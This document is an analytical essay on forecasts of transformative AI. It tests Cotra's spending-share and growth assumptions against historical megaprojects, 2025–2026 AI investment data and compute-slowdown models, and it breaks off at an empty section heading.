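The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, in which a panel directly forecast the date of a milestone. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The milestone was a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

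The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047 on the same assumption. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply a probability of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s.

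The 40% is close to Cotra's original 46% by 2050, but the two figures measure different things. Cotra's figure is the probability that someone could afford to train a transformative model. The survey's milestone requires a finished product, a limit on its running cost and agreement among the panel, but no change in economic growth. The survey also didn't record what the panel assumed about spending, hardware or algorithms, so its dates can't replace any input in the models.

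Its near-term questions are easier to check. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

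## Are one per cent of GDP and three per cent growth plausible?

Both assumptions are somewhat high. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took at most about 0.4% of US GDP in their peak years, while Cotra's spending share implies a project that takes 1% a year for five years. The AI industry as a whole passed 1% of GDP in 2025, but OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5 cost less than 0.002%. Growth of 3% is about a percentage point above trend, but using the trend rate would delay the baseline date by only half a year.

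### How Cotra reached 1%

Cotra started from public megaprojects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon, suggested to her that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. She expected transformative AI to be more valuable than either, both economically and strategically, so she raised this to 1% a year for five years. She then assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run:

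1% of GDP a year × 5 years ÷ 5 = 1% of one year's GDP

The two fives cancel, leaving 1% on both sides, which is easy to misread. The 1% a year on the left pays for everything, including experiments, staff and data, while the 1% on the right pays for a single training run. In the baseline example, spending reaches its ceiling in 2042 with a $400 billion run, so the whole project would cost about $2 trillion.

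Cotra's starting figure of 0.75% of GDP is too high for either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the US Congress, put both at 0.4% of GDP in their peak years. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, gave the same figure for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for all of NASA at the peak of Apollo. Cotra's figure is close to the one for NASA, but NASA had other programmes too, and Apollo received $3.0 billion of its $4.5 billion in the 1966 fiscal year.

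Cotra's assumed total spending is closer to historical precedent than the assumed yearly rate. Cotra's starting point of 0.75% of GDP a year for four years adds up to 3% of one year's GDP. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years, about six and a half times what it cost in 1966. If that year's spending was 0.4% of GDP, the whole programme cost about 2.6% of one year's GDP. The Manhattan Project lasted five fiscal years, so it must have cost less than 2%.

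Raising the total from 3% to 5% was a judgement, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. Governments sometimes pay far more than they planned. The first estimate put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project ended up costing $2.2 billion. By February 1944, leaders in Congress had given the War Department what Stine calls "essentially a 'blank check'", although they knew almost nothing about the project.

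But Stine also examined energy research, a national priority that never got this kind of money. US government spending on it peaked at 0.1% of GDP after the oil crisis of 1973. The bomb and the Moon landing were concrete goals with the government as the customer, whereas energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to succeed commercially. Transformative AI looks more like energy research in both respects, because there is no agreed test for it and most of the customers are private. But AI has attracted a huge amount of private money, so it depends much less on government funding.

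### How much of a project is the final run?

In 2020 Cotra thought a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run. She expected this ratio to fall to between two and ten as training runs became more expensive and gave developers more reason to economise on everything else. Her factor of five comes from the middle of that later range.

OpenAI's spending allows a rough test. The company spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. That is 17.5 times the estimated $400 million cost of training GPT-4.5, well above a ratio of five.

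The ratio is too high in that the $7 billion includes the cost of serving ChatGPT's users and training other models. This is offset to some extent because the figure leaves out staff and data, and covers only one year of a project that may have lasted longer. The ratio suggests that the largest run was still a small part of a leading developer's costs in 2024, as Cotra thought it was in 2020. It can't show whether the ratio will fall to five once a run costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

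The table shows how the spending share changes with each step of the calculation.

| Assumptions | Whole project, as a share of one year's GDP | Project cost ÷ run cost | Spending share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 5% | 5 | 1% |
| No increase for AI's greater value | 3% | 5 | 0.6% |
| Apollo's actual total | 2.6% | 5 | 0.5% |
| Cotra's total, lowest later ratio | 5% | 2 | 2.5% |
| Cotra's total, highest later ratio | 5% | 10 | 0.5% |
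| Cotra's total, OpenAI's 2024 ratio | 5% | 17.5 | 0.3% |
| Apollo's total, OpenAI's 2024 ratio | 2.6% | 17.5 | 0.15% |

Only one of the alternatives gives a share above 1%. If the megaprojects are the main evidence, 1% is therefore a poor central estimate, though still possible.

### A limit or a prediction?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the draft for the Alignment Newsletter, made a related objection. He thought Cotra's spending figures were closer to upper bounds than to predictions.

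His example was the $1 billion run she expected in 2025. If a whole project costs ten times as much as its final run, this project would have cost $10 billion. Google's yearly research budget was then $26 billion, so the project would have taken about 40% of one year's budget, or about 10% of four years' budgets. He found that share remarkably high for something only five years away, though he didn't rule it out.

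Shah was right about the cost of a single training run, since GPT-4.5 cost less than half of $1 billion. But he underestimated how much AI companies were willing to spend overall. OpenAI, a much smaller company than Google, spent $7 billion on computing in 2024 and reportedly $16 billion in 2025, though most of that money did not go into one training run.

His distinction matters even more for the ceiling. In Cotra's model, the developer pays the full 1% as soon as spending growth allows it, and can do so again in every later year. The baseline therefore requires somebody to be ready to pay for a run at the ceiling in each year from 2042 to 2052, even after slightly smaller runs have failed to produce transformative AI. Stine found that funding for all three US programmes rose and then fell, both quickly. A government that had just spent 5% of a year's GDP without success might not try again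 for a long time.

### The choice of economy

Cotra applied the 1% to the GDP of the largest country. A commenter on the draft found this odd, because a multinational company may see itself as global and may depend more on the world economy than on any one nation's. Using world output would raise the ceiling by two or three doublings. The commenter calculated that, at one doubling every two years, these would take four to six years.

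The commenter was less sure that companies could match a state's effort. A company such as Alphabet doesn't have to pay for welfare or an army, so it could put a larger fraction of its resources into AI, but it has far fewer resources than a whole economy. The commenter guessed that these differences would roughly cancel out, leaving a ceiling about four times as high as Cotra's.

Cotra chose national GDP over world output mainly because it offered more historical comparisons. When she considered using world output, she wanted to lower the percentage, because she expected coordination to be weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation.

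Her reply seems right. The 1% comes from projects that one national government paid for, and nobody has a record of comparable projects paid for by the whole world. A forecaster who applies the percentage to a different economy should therefore reconsider the percentage too. The commenter's figure of four to six years is also too high, since quadrupling the ceiling brings the baseline date forward by only 2.4 years.

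Cotra also described a better method that avoids the choice. A forecaster could estimate how much value a transformative model would create, how much of that value its developer could keep, and how large the leading companies would be by then. The forecaster could then calculate how much a rational company should invest. The commenter replied that some of the money might not be rational in this sense, since rich owners sometimes pay for things out of altruism or curiosity. Cotra thought companies were more likely to spend less than the rational amount, because they might not be able to raise enough capital.

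### Single projects and whole industries

Much larger shares of GDP have gone into new technology, but only when whole industries did the spending.

Railways are the usual example, and the estimates vary widely. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, who put US railway investment at 6% of GDP in the late 1800s. A figure of 20% also circulates online. A forum user, tripletao, looked for its source and instead found a working paper from the College of William & Mary. That paper puts railway investment at 2.5% of GDP in the 1830s and 1840s and 2.9% in the 1850s, but 4.3% for 1848 to 1854. Kedrosky's estimate and the paper's cover different decades, so both could be right, but neither supports 20%.

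Estimates for the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s are closer together. Kedrosky put its peak at 1% of GDP. Slok, chief economist at an investment firm, put it at 1.2% in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), and Wachter and Wachter put it at about 1.5% in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). Slok also gives 6.6% of GDP for the US housing boom in 2005.

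Even in the extreme case of war production, a project that might have decided the war got only a small share of government spending. Stine puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending, which implies that the US government was spending about 40% of GDP at the time.

| Spending | Share of US GDP | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% at its peak | One project |
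| Apollo | 0.4% at its peak | One programme |
| NASA during Apollo | 0.8% at its peak | One agency with several programmes |
| Telecommunications, around 2000 | 1% to 1.5% at its peak | A whole industry |
| Railways, 1850s | 2.9% on average | A whole industry |
| Railways, late 1800s | 6% | A whole industry |
| Housing, 2005 | 6.6% at its peak | A whole industry |
| US government in the Second World War | about 40% | All federal spending |

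The rows for whole industries show that an economy can move several per cent of its output into one technology, but they provide little evidence about whether one organisation could spend that much. Hundreds of companies built the railways, and a line could start earning money as soon as it opened. A training run that falls short of transformative AI may also produce a valuable model, but the developer has to pay for the entire run before finding out.

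Some booms outside the United States were larger still. Relative to the size of the economy, Japan's investment in commercial property in the 1980s and Australia's investment in mining in the 2000s each rose more than five times as much as AI investment in the United States had by 2025 (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*).

### AI spending in 2025 and 2026

Wachter and Wachter added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from company filings. Their combined spending rose from $155 billion in 2022, or 0.6% of US GDP, to $381 billion in 2025, or 1.2%. The companies' forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, or 2.4%. For 2027, Wachter and Wachter estimated $1.09 trillion, or 3.4%, but none of the companies had published a forecast for that year.

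These percentages are worldwide spending divided by the GDP of one country, and the spending includes warehouses and offices as well as data centres. It excludes spending by xAI and several companies that rent out computing power, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

Official statistics, which count only what companies build and install in the United States, give lower figures. Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, put data centres at about 0.5% of US GDP in mid-2025. Adding chip factories brought the total to 1%. The official statistics for data centres cover construction, so the economists estimated spending on the equipment inside by assuming it costs three times as much as the building. All investment in information technology, including ordinary office software, had reached 5% of GDP, more than at the height of the dot-com boom in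 2000.

One company's spending is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for the company's 2026 computing bill of $50 billion, or about 0.16% of US GDP. That is three times the 2025 bill. A single training run costs even less.

| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of five companies, 2026 forecast | $755 billion | 2.4% |
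| OpenAI's computing bill, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| OpenAI's computing bill, 2024 | $7 billion | 0.02% |
| Training run for GPT-4.5 | $0.4 billion | 0.001% |
| One run at Cotra's ceiling, 2026 | $315 billion | 1% |

A training run at Cotra's ceiling would cost almost 800 times as much as GPT-4.5 and six times as much as all the computing OpenAI planned to buy in 2026, so the industry's 2.4% doesn't mean the world has already passed that ceiling.

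A simple product connects the industry to the single run:

share for one run = industry's share of GDP × leading developer's part of the industry × largest run's part of that developer's computing

Epoch AI expected the whole industry's capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. OpenAI's computing bill is about 5% of that. If its largest training run still took 6% of its computing, as figures suggest it did in 2024, that run would cost roughly $3 billion, or about 0.01% of GDP.

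For a single training run to cost 1% of GDP while the industry stayed at 3%, one developer would have to account for two-thirds of the industry's spending and put half of that into the run. If the leading developer accounted for 15% and put a fifth of that into the run, the run would cost 0.09% of GDP. The industry could also grow, but with those same shares it would have to reach a third of GDP, close to the scale of a world war, before one run cost 1%.

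The middle factor is the most likely to rise. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips, and the five developers with the most probably used less than half in total. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the rest. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the two companies started with 20% of the world's total and increased their computing power fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would use about 80% within five years.

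The last factor could go either way. Cotra expected developers to concentrate their spending on the final training run, but a company with hundreds of millions of users also needs chips to serve them. Serving them brings in revenue that pays for the next run, so a developer can't easily stop.

### What Apollo-scale funding would buy

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, asked what would happen if the US government combined private AI resources in a national project. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

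They used NASA's peak share of 0.8% of GDP, about $244 billion a year. The calculation has three steps:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years. Hardware takes 80% of the money, and a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year.
2. The starting price is that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, which delivers about 2.2e10 FLOP per second for each dollar.
3. All the chips work on one training run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, with less precise arithmetic that doubles the speed.

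The result is 1.2e29 FLOP. A second estimate, from Nvidia's expected sales to US companies, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3e29 FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run known at the time.

In the worked example, cheaper hardware and rising spending alone wouldn't provide that much computation until about 2035, and that amount would still be more than six orders of magnitude below the baseline requirement. If the requirement is roughly right, a national project in the 2020s would fail whatever share of GDP it received.

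The calculation also shows a cost that Cotra's ceiling leaves out. Her model charges a training run only for the part of each chip's life that it uses. If developers replace chips after two years, a 100-day run uses about a seventh of their life. By this measure, the 1.2e29 FLOP run costs about $80 billion, or 0.26% of GDP, but the project spends $732 billion, nine times as much, even before counting most of the staff and experiments.

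A training run that cost the full 1% of GDP would therefore need hardware worth about 7% of GDP to finish in 100 days, or 2% to finish in a year. The owner of those chips would have to find another use for them before and after the run. This is much easier to imagine in an economy that already has a very large AI industry, where a developer or government could borrow existing chips for a few months. The industry's share of GDP would then limit the size of the run more than any one organisation's budget would.

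Electricity was the other constraint Berg and Ho examined. The 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power stations of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But energy companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in the United States in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority. Berg and Ho concluded that power would limit the project no more than chip supply would.

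There are reasons to doubt that a country could quickly scale up AI training by spending one per cent of GDP on it. A government might spend that much only because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of advanced chips. The extra demand could push up chip prices. Developers also need time to test each increase in scale, and more money can't easily shorten that time.

Private companies have since largely exceeded this scale without a national project. The five companies' forecast spending for 2026 is three times the $244 billion that Berg and Ho assumed would be spent in a year. OpenAI expected its data centres to reach at least about ten gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. A government could now contribute mainly by bringing chips under one organisation, which Berg and Ho estimated would multiply the largest project's computing power four- to fivefold without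 any extra spending.

### What could keep the money coming, or stop it

Revenue growth is the best argument that spending can keep rising. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. With this much revenue, developers can afford larger training runs without having to raise money on the promise of a distant goal.

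But the spending is also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that capital spending was taking up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI chips, they can keep increasing their computing power fourfold a year only if the industry more than doubles its capital spending every year. Two doublings from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $4 trillion in 2029, or about 12% of US GDP, which is about twice the share spent during the housing boom. Epoch AI thought this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

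Some people in the industry expect something close to this. Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who envisions infrastructure spending of "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Financial analysts expect much less. According to Slok, their consensus is that the large cloud companies will spend about 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, so the share would stop rising.

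Borrowing can fill the gap for a while. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) found that bonds had become the large cloud companies' main source of outside finance, with new issues of more than $100 billion. Private credit funds, which lend directly instead of through banks or bond markets, had increased their loans to AI-related companies from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. These loans carried about the same interest rates as loans to other companies, while share prices implied very large future profits, so either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the returns.

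The borrowing could also spread the damage if AI disappoints. According to BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the five largest cloud companies' spending plans were outpacing their earnings and free cash flow. If they slowed construction, many of their suppliers could struggle to repay their own debts. Much of the financing is opaque, and some is circular. For example, a chip maker buys a stake in an AI developer, which commits to buying chips for several years. If one company in the circle earns less than it expected, the others lose sales and the value of their investments at the same time.

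Earlier investment booms are discouraging precedents. The BIS compares AI with the canals of the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom. Each was based on a real technological breakthrough, attracted more capital than the returns could justify, and ended in a recession. *The AI investment race* (2026) offers one possible reason for such overinvestment. In its model, companies that expect only a few winners each invest more than they would if they could coordinate, and total investment is about 50% above the efficient level.

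A crash would probably undermine forecasts of transformative AI within ten years more than it would the baseline. If the largest run stayed at $1 billion until 2030 and its cost then doubled every two years, spending would reach the ceiling around 2047, before the baseline date of 2052. The railways stayed in use after their investors lost their money, but AI chips wear out or become obsolete much faster, so an AI crash would leave less behind.

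Physical shortages affect the forecast differently, because they reduce what a dollar buys. Epoch AI reported that AI chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, while Cotra's model assumes that prices fall steadily however much developers spend. BIS described growing shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. Manufacturers of gas turbines for liquefied natural gas plants had orders for the next three to five years. If the same manufacturers supply power stations, Berg and Ho's plan would work only with turbines already on order.

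A government could also get more computation for the same money by forcing prices down. One commenter on the tournament comparison noted that Nvidia charged $33,000 for an H100 but might still break even at $1,500, judging by the price of a consumer chip of similar size. If so, a state that forced the price down to cost would get 22 times as much computation for the same share of GDP, which would bring the baseline date forward by about five years. The real saving would be much smaller, since $1,500 leaves out most of the expensive memory, the networking and the data centre. Even so, the amount of computation that a given share of GDP buys depends on the price, which a powerful enough buyer can set.

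A spending share of 0.1% to 0.5% seems easier to defend as a central range than 1%. The lower end matches a leading developer that takes 15% of an industry the size of today's and puts a fifth of that share into one run. The upper end matches a project as large as Apollo, applying Cotra's factor of five. A share of 1% or more would probably require either a government that brought the whole industry together or an industry several times larger than in 2026. Either could happen by the 2040s, so forecasters should still allow for a share that high. Using 0.1% instead of 1% would delay the baseline date by about four years.

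### Growth of 3%

Cotra's 3% a year is growth after inflation, because her model measures everything in 2020 dollars. This is faster than is usually expected for a rich country. In BIS's long-run simulations, output without a large effect from AI keeps growing at its historical trend of 2% a year. One alternative scenario adds a lasting productivity gain to that trend, but BIS points out that no such permanent increase has happened since the Industrial Revolution. Most estimates of AI's effect on overall productivity growth are below one percentage point a year, so even if such a gain lasted, it would not quite raise growth from 2% to 3%.

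Recent US growth is also closer to 2%. Wachter and Wachter report that real GDP in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.2% higher than a year before, and that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the increase. Without it, growth would have been about 1.8%. If AI investment is already raising growth, a model that assumes 3% growth and then adds an AI boom counts part of that investment twice.

Cotra's assumption of 3% growth fits the longer record better. The US economy grew by more than 3% a year on average in the second half of the twentieth century, when its workforce was expanding quickly. A forecaster who expects 3% for the rest of this century needs a reason why growth would return to that pace, such as high immigration or a large gain in productivity. By 2100, an economy that grows by 3% a year would be about nine times its size in 2025, compared with about four and a half times at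 2%.

Annual growth of 3% fits the world economy better than the American one. Cotra described the present pace as a doubling every 25 years, which is about 2.8% a year. Poorer countries can grow faster because they can adopt technology already developed elsewhere. A forecaster who ties the ceiling to world output therefore has a good case for 3%, but one who ties it to US GDP should use something closer to 2%.

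China could overtake the United States as the largest economy. Its GDP is about two-thirds of the US figure at market exchange rates. If China grew by 4% a year and the United States by 2%, China would become the largest economy in about 2046 and would be 13% larger than the United States by 2052. The ceiling would then be only 13% below the baseline, and the date would be about three months later. If China grew more slowly, it would overtake the United States later, or perhaps never, and US GDP would set the ceiling until then. Even if the largest economy grew by only 1.5% a year throughout, the date would be only about eight months later than in the baseline.

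## What would slower spending do to present forecasts?

If spending on AI keeps growing at its present pace, a leading developer's total computing bill will reach 1% of US GDP in about two years, and the cost of its largest training run will do so in about five. How much slower spending growth would delay transformative AI depends mainly on whether algorithms keep improving despite it. In the worked example, lowering the spending ceiling tenfold delays the forecast date by 1.6 years if algorithms keep improving, and by 7.5 years if algorithmic progress slows along with computing power.

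### The time left before the ceiling

One per cent of US GDP was about $315 billion in 2026, roughly six times OpenAI's computing bill of $50 billion. If the bill grows 2.5-fold a year, the time left is the gap divided by the yearly growth, both as logarithms:

log(315 ÷ 50) ÷ log(2.5) = 0.80 ÷ 0.40 = 2.0 years

The table repeats this for a training run that takes 5% to 10% of the bill, and for slightly faster growth.

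| Spending in 2026 | Gap to 1% of GDP | Years left at 2.5-fold growth | Years left at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing bill of $50 billion | 6-fold | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Training run of $5 billion | 63-fold | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Training run of $2.5 billion | 126-fold | 5.3 | 4.4 |

GDP growth raises the ceiling in the meantime, but this adds less than four months even to the longest of these times.

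Cotra's 1% limits both a project's total yearly spending and the cost of its final run. OpenAI's bill, which includes the cost of serving users, would reach the yearly limit in 2028. Its largest run would reach the limit for a single run in 2030 or 2031, more than ten years earlier than in the baseline example, where spending doubles only every two years. With a maximum spending share of 0.1% to 0.5%, the run would reach its limit between 2028 and 2031.

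### If algorithms improve regardless of spending

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or 0.62 orders of magnitude, even after spending stops growing. A spending ceiling ten times lower therefore delays the forecast by 1 ÷ 0.62 = 1.6 years. At Cotra's 2020 rates, the delay was almost four years.

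This calculation assumes that algorithmic progress does not depend on spending, which is doubtful. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need the same chips as training runs, so a developer that can't afford more chips can't run many more experiments.

### A model in which algorithms depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite, that algorithmic progress depends entirely on the computation available for experiments. They forecast METR's time horizon instead of the date of transformative AI.

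METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures time horizons. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert. For each AI model, it fits a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of completing the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance is one half. The horizon measures human working time, so an AI model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

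From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, while computing power also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues combine these two facts with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C the computation used for training, E the computation used for experiments, and A the gain from better algorithms. In the first equation, the horizon is some function F of effective compute alone. The second is a standard economic model of research, in which more experiments produce faster progress and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

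The main result follows in four steps:

1. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. When E grows steadily, this rate settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E. If A grew any faster, ideas would get harder to find faster than experiments could make up for it.
2. Effective compute therefore grows at the rate of C plus λ ÷ β times the rate of E.
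3. Since the horizon and computing power have both grown at constant rates, F must be a power law. This means that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
4. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, C and E grow at the same rate, and the equations reduce to one:

growth of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

γ is the exponent of the power law. The paper estimates it at about 0.45 and takes a value of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, ten times more computing power eventually makes the horizon 7.7 times longer. Larger training runs account for a factor of 2.8, and the algorithms that researchers discover with the extra experiments account for another 2.7.

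Because everything in the last equation except the growth of compute is constant, halving that growth halves the growth of the horizon.

### The delays under OpenAI's projections

To turn this into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its computing costs up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, computing power grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after. They extend the 2029–2030 growth rate into later years and assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

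| Milestone | Delay compared with the continued trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after 2028. An AI model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length later, and more of the growth needed to get there falls in the slow period.

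In the last row, each tenfold increase in training computation lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. Progress then needs ever larger increases in computation while growth in computation is slowing, so the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

### How good is the evidence for this model?

The paper tests its assumption about F on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons should come from computation alone. On a logarithmic scale, the relationship between horizon and training computation was close to a straight line, with about the same slope in both families. After a correction for how efficiently each model used its training computation, a single slope explained 95% of the remaining variation. The line flattened slightly for the largest models,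 which is the reason for the version with diminishing returns.

But this experiment tests only the first equation. It holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments. The historical trends can't settle this either, because computing power and the number of researchers grew during the same years. The data would look much the same if growth in the number of researchers had produced most of the progress.

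The paper's appendix adds human researchers to the second equation and gives them about two-thirds of the weight. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown much more slowly than its computing power. It would be much larger if AI systems could do the researchers' work, since the number of AI workers can rise far faster than the number of employees.

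Some forecasters expect a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, and progress accelerates without any more chips. The main model excludes this by assuming that extra researchers, whether people or AI, add nothing. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their forecasts hold only until such a feedback loop begins. The long delays they forecast are therefore not evidence against one.

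Progress since 2024 also fits poorly with strict proportionality. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised figures for 2026, time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, and growth in computing power has not sped up nearly as much. The post forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speedup to developers moving computation into reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same pace once it makes up a sizable part of their spending. If that is right, the proportional relationship could still hold over a decade, but it's a poor guide to any two-year period.

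### What this does to the worked example

The table applies the equations to the worked example. The middle column repeats the earlier results for measured growth rates, with spending reaching the ceiling in 2031. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows from that year on by the same proportion as growth in physical computation.

| | Algorithms improve threefold a year throughout | Algorithmic progress slows with compute |
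|---|---|---|
| Date with a spending share of 1% | 2036 | 2043 |
| Delay if GDP grows by 2% a year | 1 month | 7 months |
| Delay if the share is 0.5% | 6 months | 2.3 years |
| Delay if the share is 0.1% | 1.6 years | 7.5 years |

The ceiling alone now delays the forecast arrival of transformative AI by seven years, and errors in the spending share matter more than they did with Cotra's 2020 inputs. Faster algorithms no longer make up for a low ceiling, because the low ceiling also slows algorithmic progress. Once spending has stalled, only cheaper hardware and GDP growth can supply the missing computation, at 0.133 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold shortfall takes 1 ÷ 0.133 = 7.5 years to make up.

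The last column cuts algorithmic progress too abruptly, in the same year that spending reaches the ceiling, whereas progress slows gradually in the second equation. If λ is 1, the slowdown takes several years and the date is about 2041 instead of 2043.

The example also assumes that spending on experiments stalls at the same time as spending on the largest run. The paper's version with diminishing returns assumes that training uses only a tenth of OpenAI's research computation, so most of the money goes into experiments. If investors limited total spending on training and experiments to 1% of GDP, the rapid growth in spending on experiments could end in 2028, two or three years before the largest run reached its own ceiling.

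The 2025 update of Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model, which put full automation at around 2030, falls between the two columns. In its central scenario, the computation for the largest training run grows fourfold a year at first, slowing to threefold in 2027 and 2.5-fold by 2030 because of cost. At the old pace, each leading developer would soon after 2030 need data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars to train its next model, and about as much again to serve users. Crox thought investors were unlikely to pay almost $1 trillion unless AI already seemed very close to human level.

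Crox also slowed algorithmic progress, from threefold to 2.25-fold a year, in case the supply of good researchers grows more slowly. Algorithmic progress falls by about 0.6 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude that compute growth falls. The drop would be 0.95 orders of magnitude under Whitfill's values, and zero if algorithms were independent of spending. Effective compute would still grow more than fivefold a year in the early 2030s.

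This middle position seems the most reasonable. Experiments matter, but researchers can also think harder about which ones to run, and AI systems increasingly help them choose.

### Compute in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes the feedback that Whitfill's model leaves out. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a developer's entire coding staff. The model estimates how much effective compute this requires by extrapolating METR's time horizon, then calculates when a leading developer will have that much.

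In this model, the developer divides its chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Algorithmic progress follows the same kind of equation as in Whitfill's model, but the research input combines experiment compute with coding labour, from people and AI, and "research taste", which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. When chips are scarce, better taste gets more out of each experiment. More coding labour also helps, but less and less as the shortage of chips becomes the main limit.

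The model assumes that growth in compute will slow from its present rate. AI Futures Project expects developers to run into limits on chip production, investment and energy, and expects the growth of their research staff to slow too.

The group's sensitivity analysis shows which parameters matter most for the date of the Automated Coder:

- how strongly the time-horizon trend accelerates, which means how much less effective compute each doubling needs than the one before
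- how long the horizon currently takes to double
- how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs

The most important parameter for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is how quickly AI improves at research taste. The effect of having ten times less experiment compute could also stretch this period beyond six and a half years.

Spending growth is on neither list because the model takes it from a separate projection rather than from a parameter that the analysis ranks. Its absence therefore doesn't prove that spending is unimportant.

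The group's explanation of why its forecast changed gives a better measure of how much slower spending matters. Its December 2025 model put a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, about five years later than its April 2025 model did. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years, and including experiment compute as an input accounted for another. A smaller effect from early automation accounted for two, and revised parameters accounted for the rest.

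The shape of the horizon trend matters much more than the spending ceiling. When Daniel Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a plain exponential one and kept his other settings, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the exponential trend gave 2030. Forecasters can therefore learn more about when coding will be automated from the next few measurements of AI models' horizons than from a better estimate of the spending ceiling.

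### How the forecasts changed in 2026

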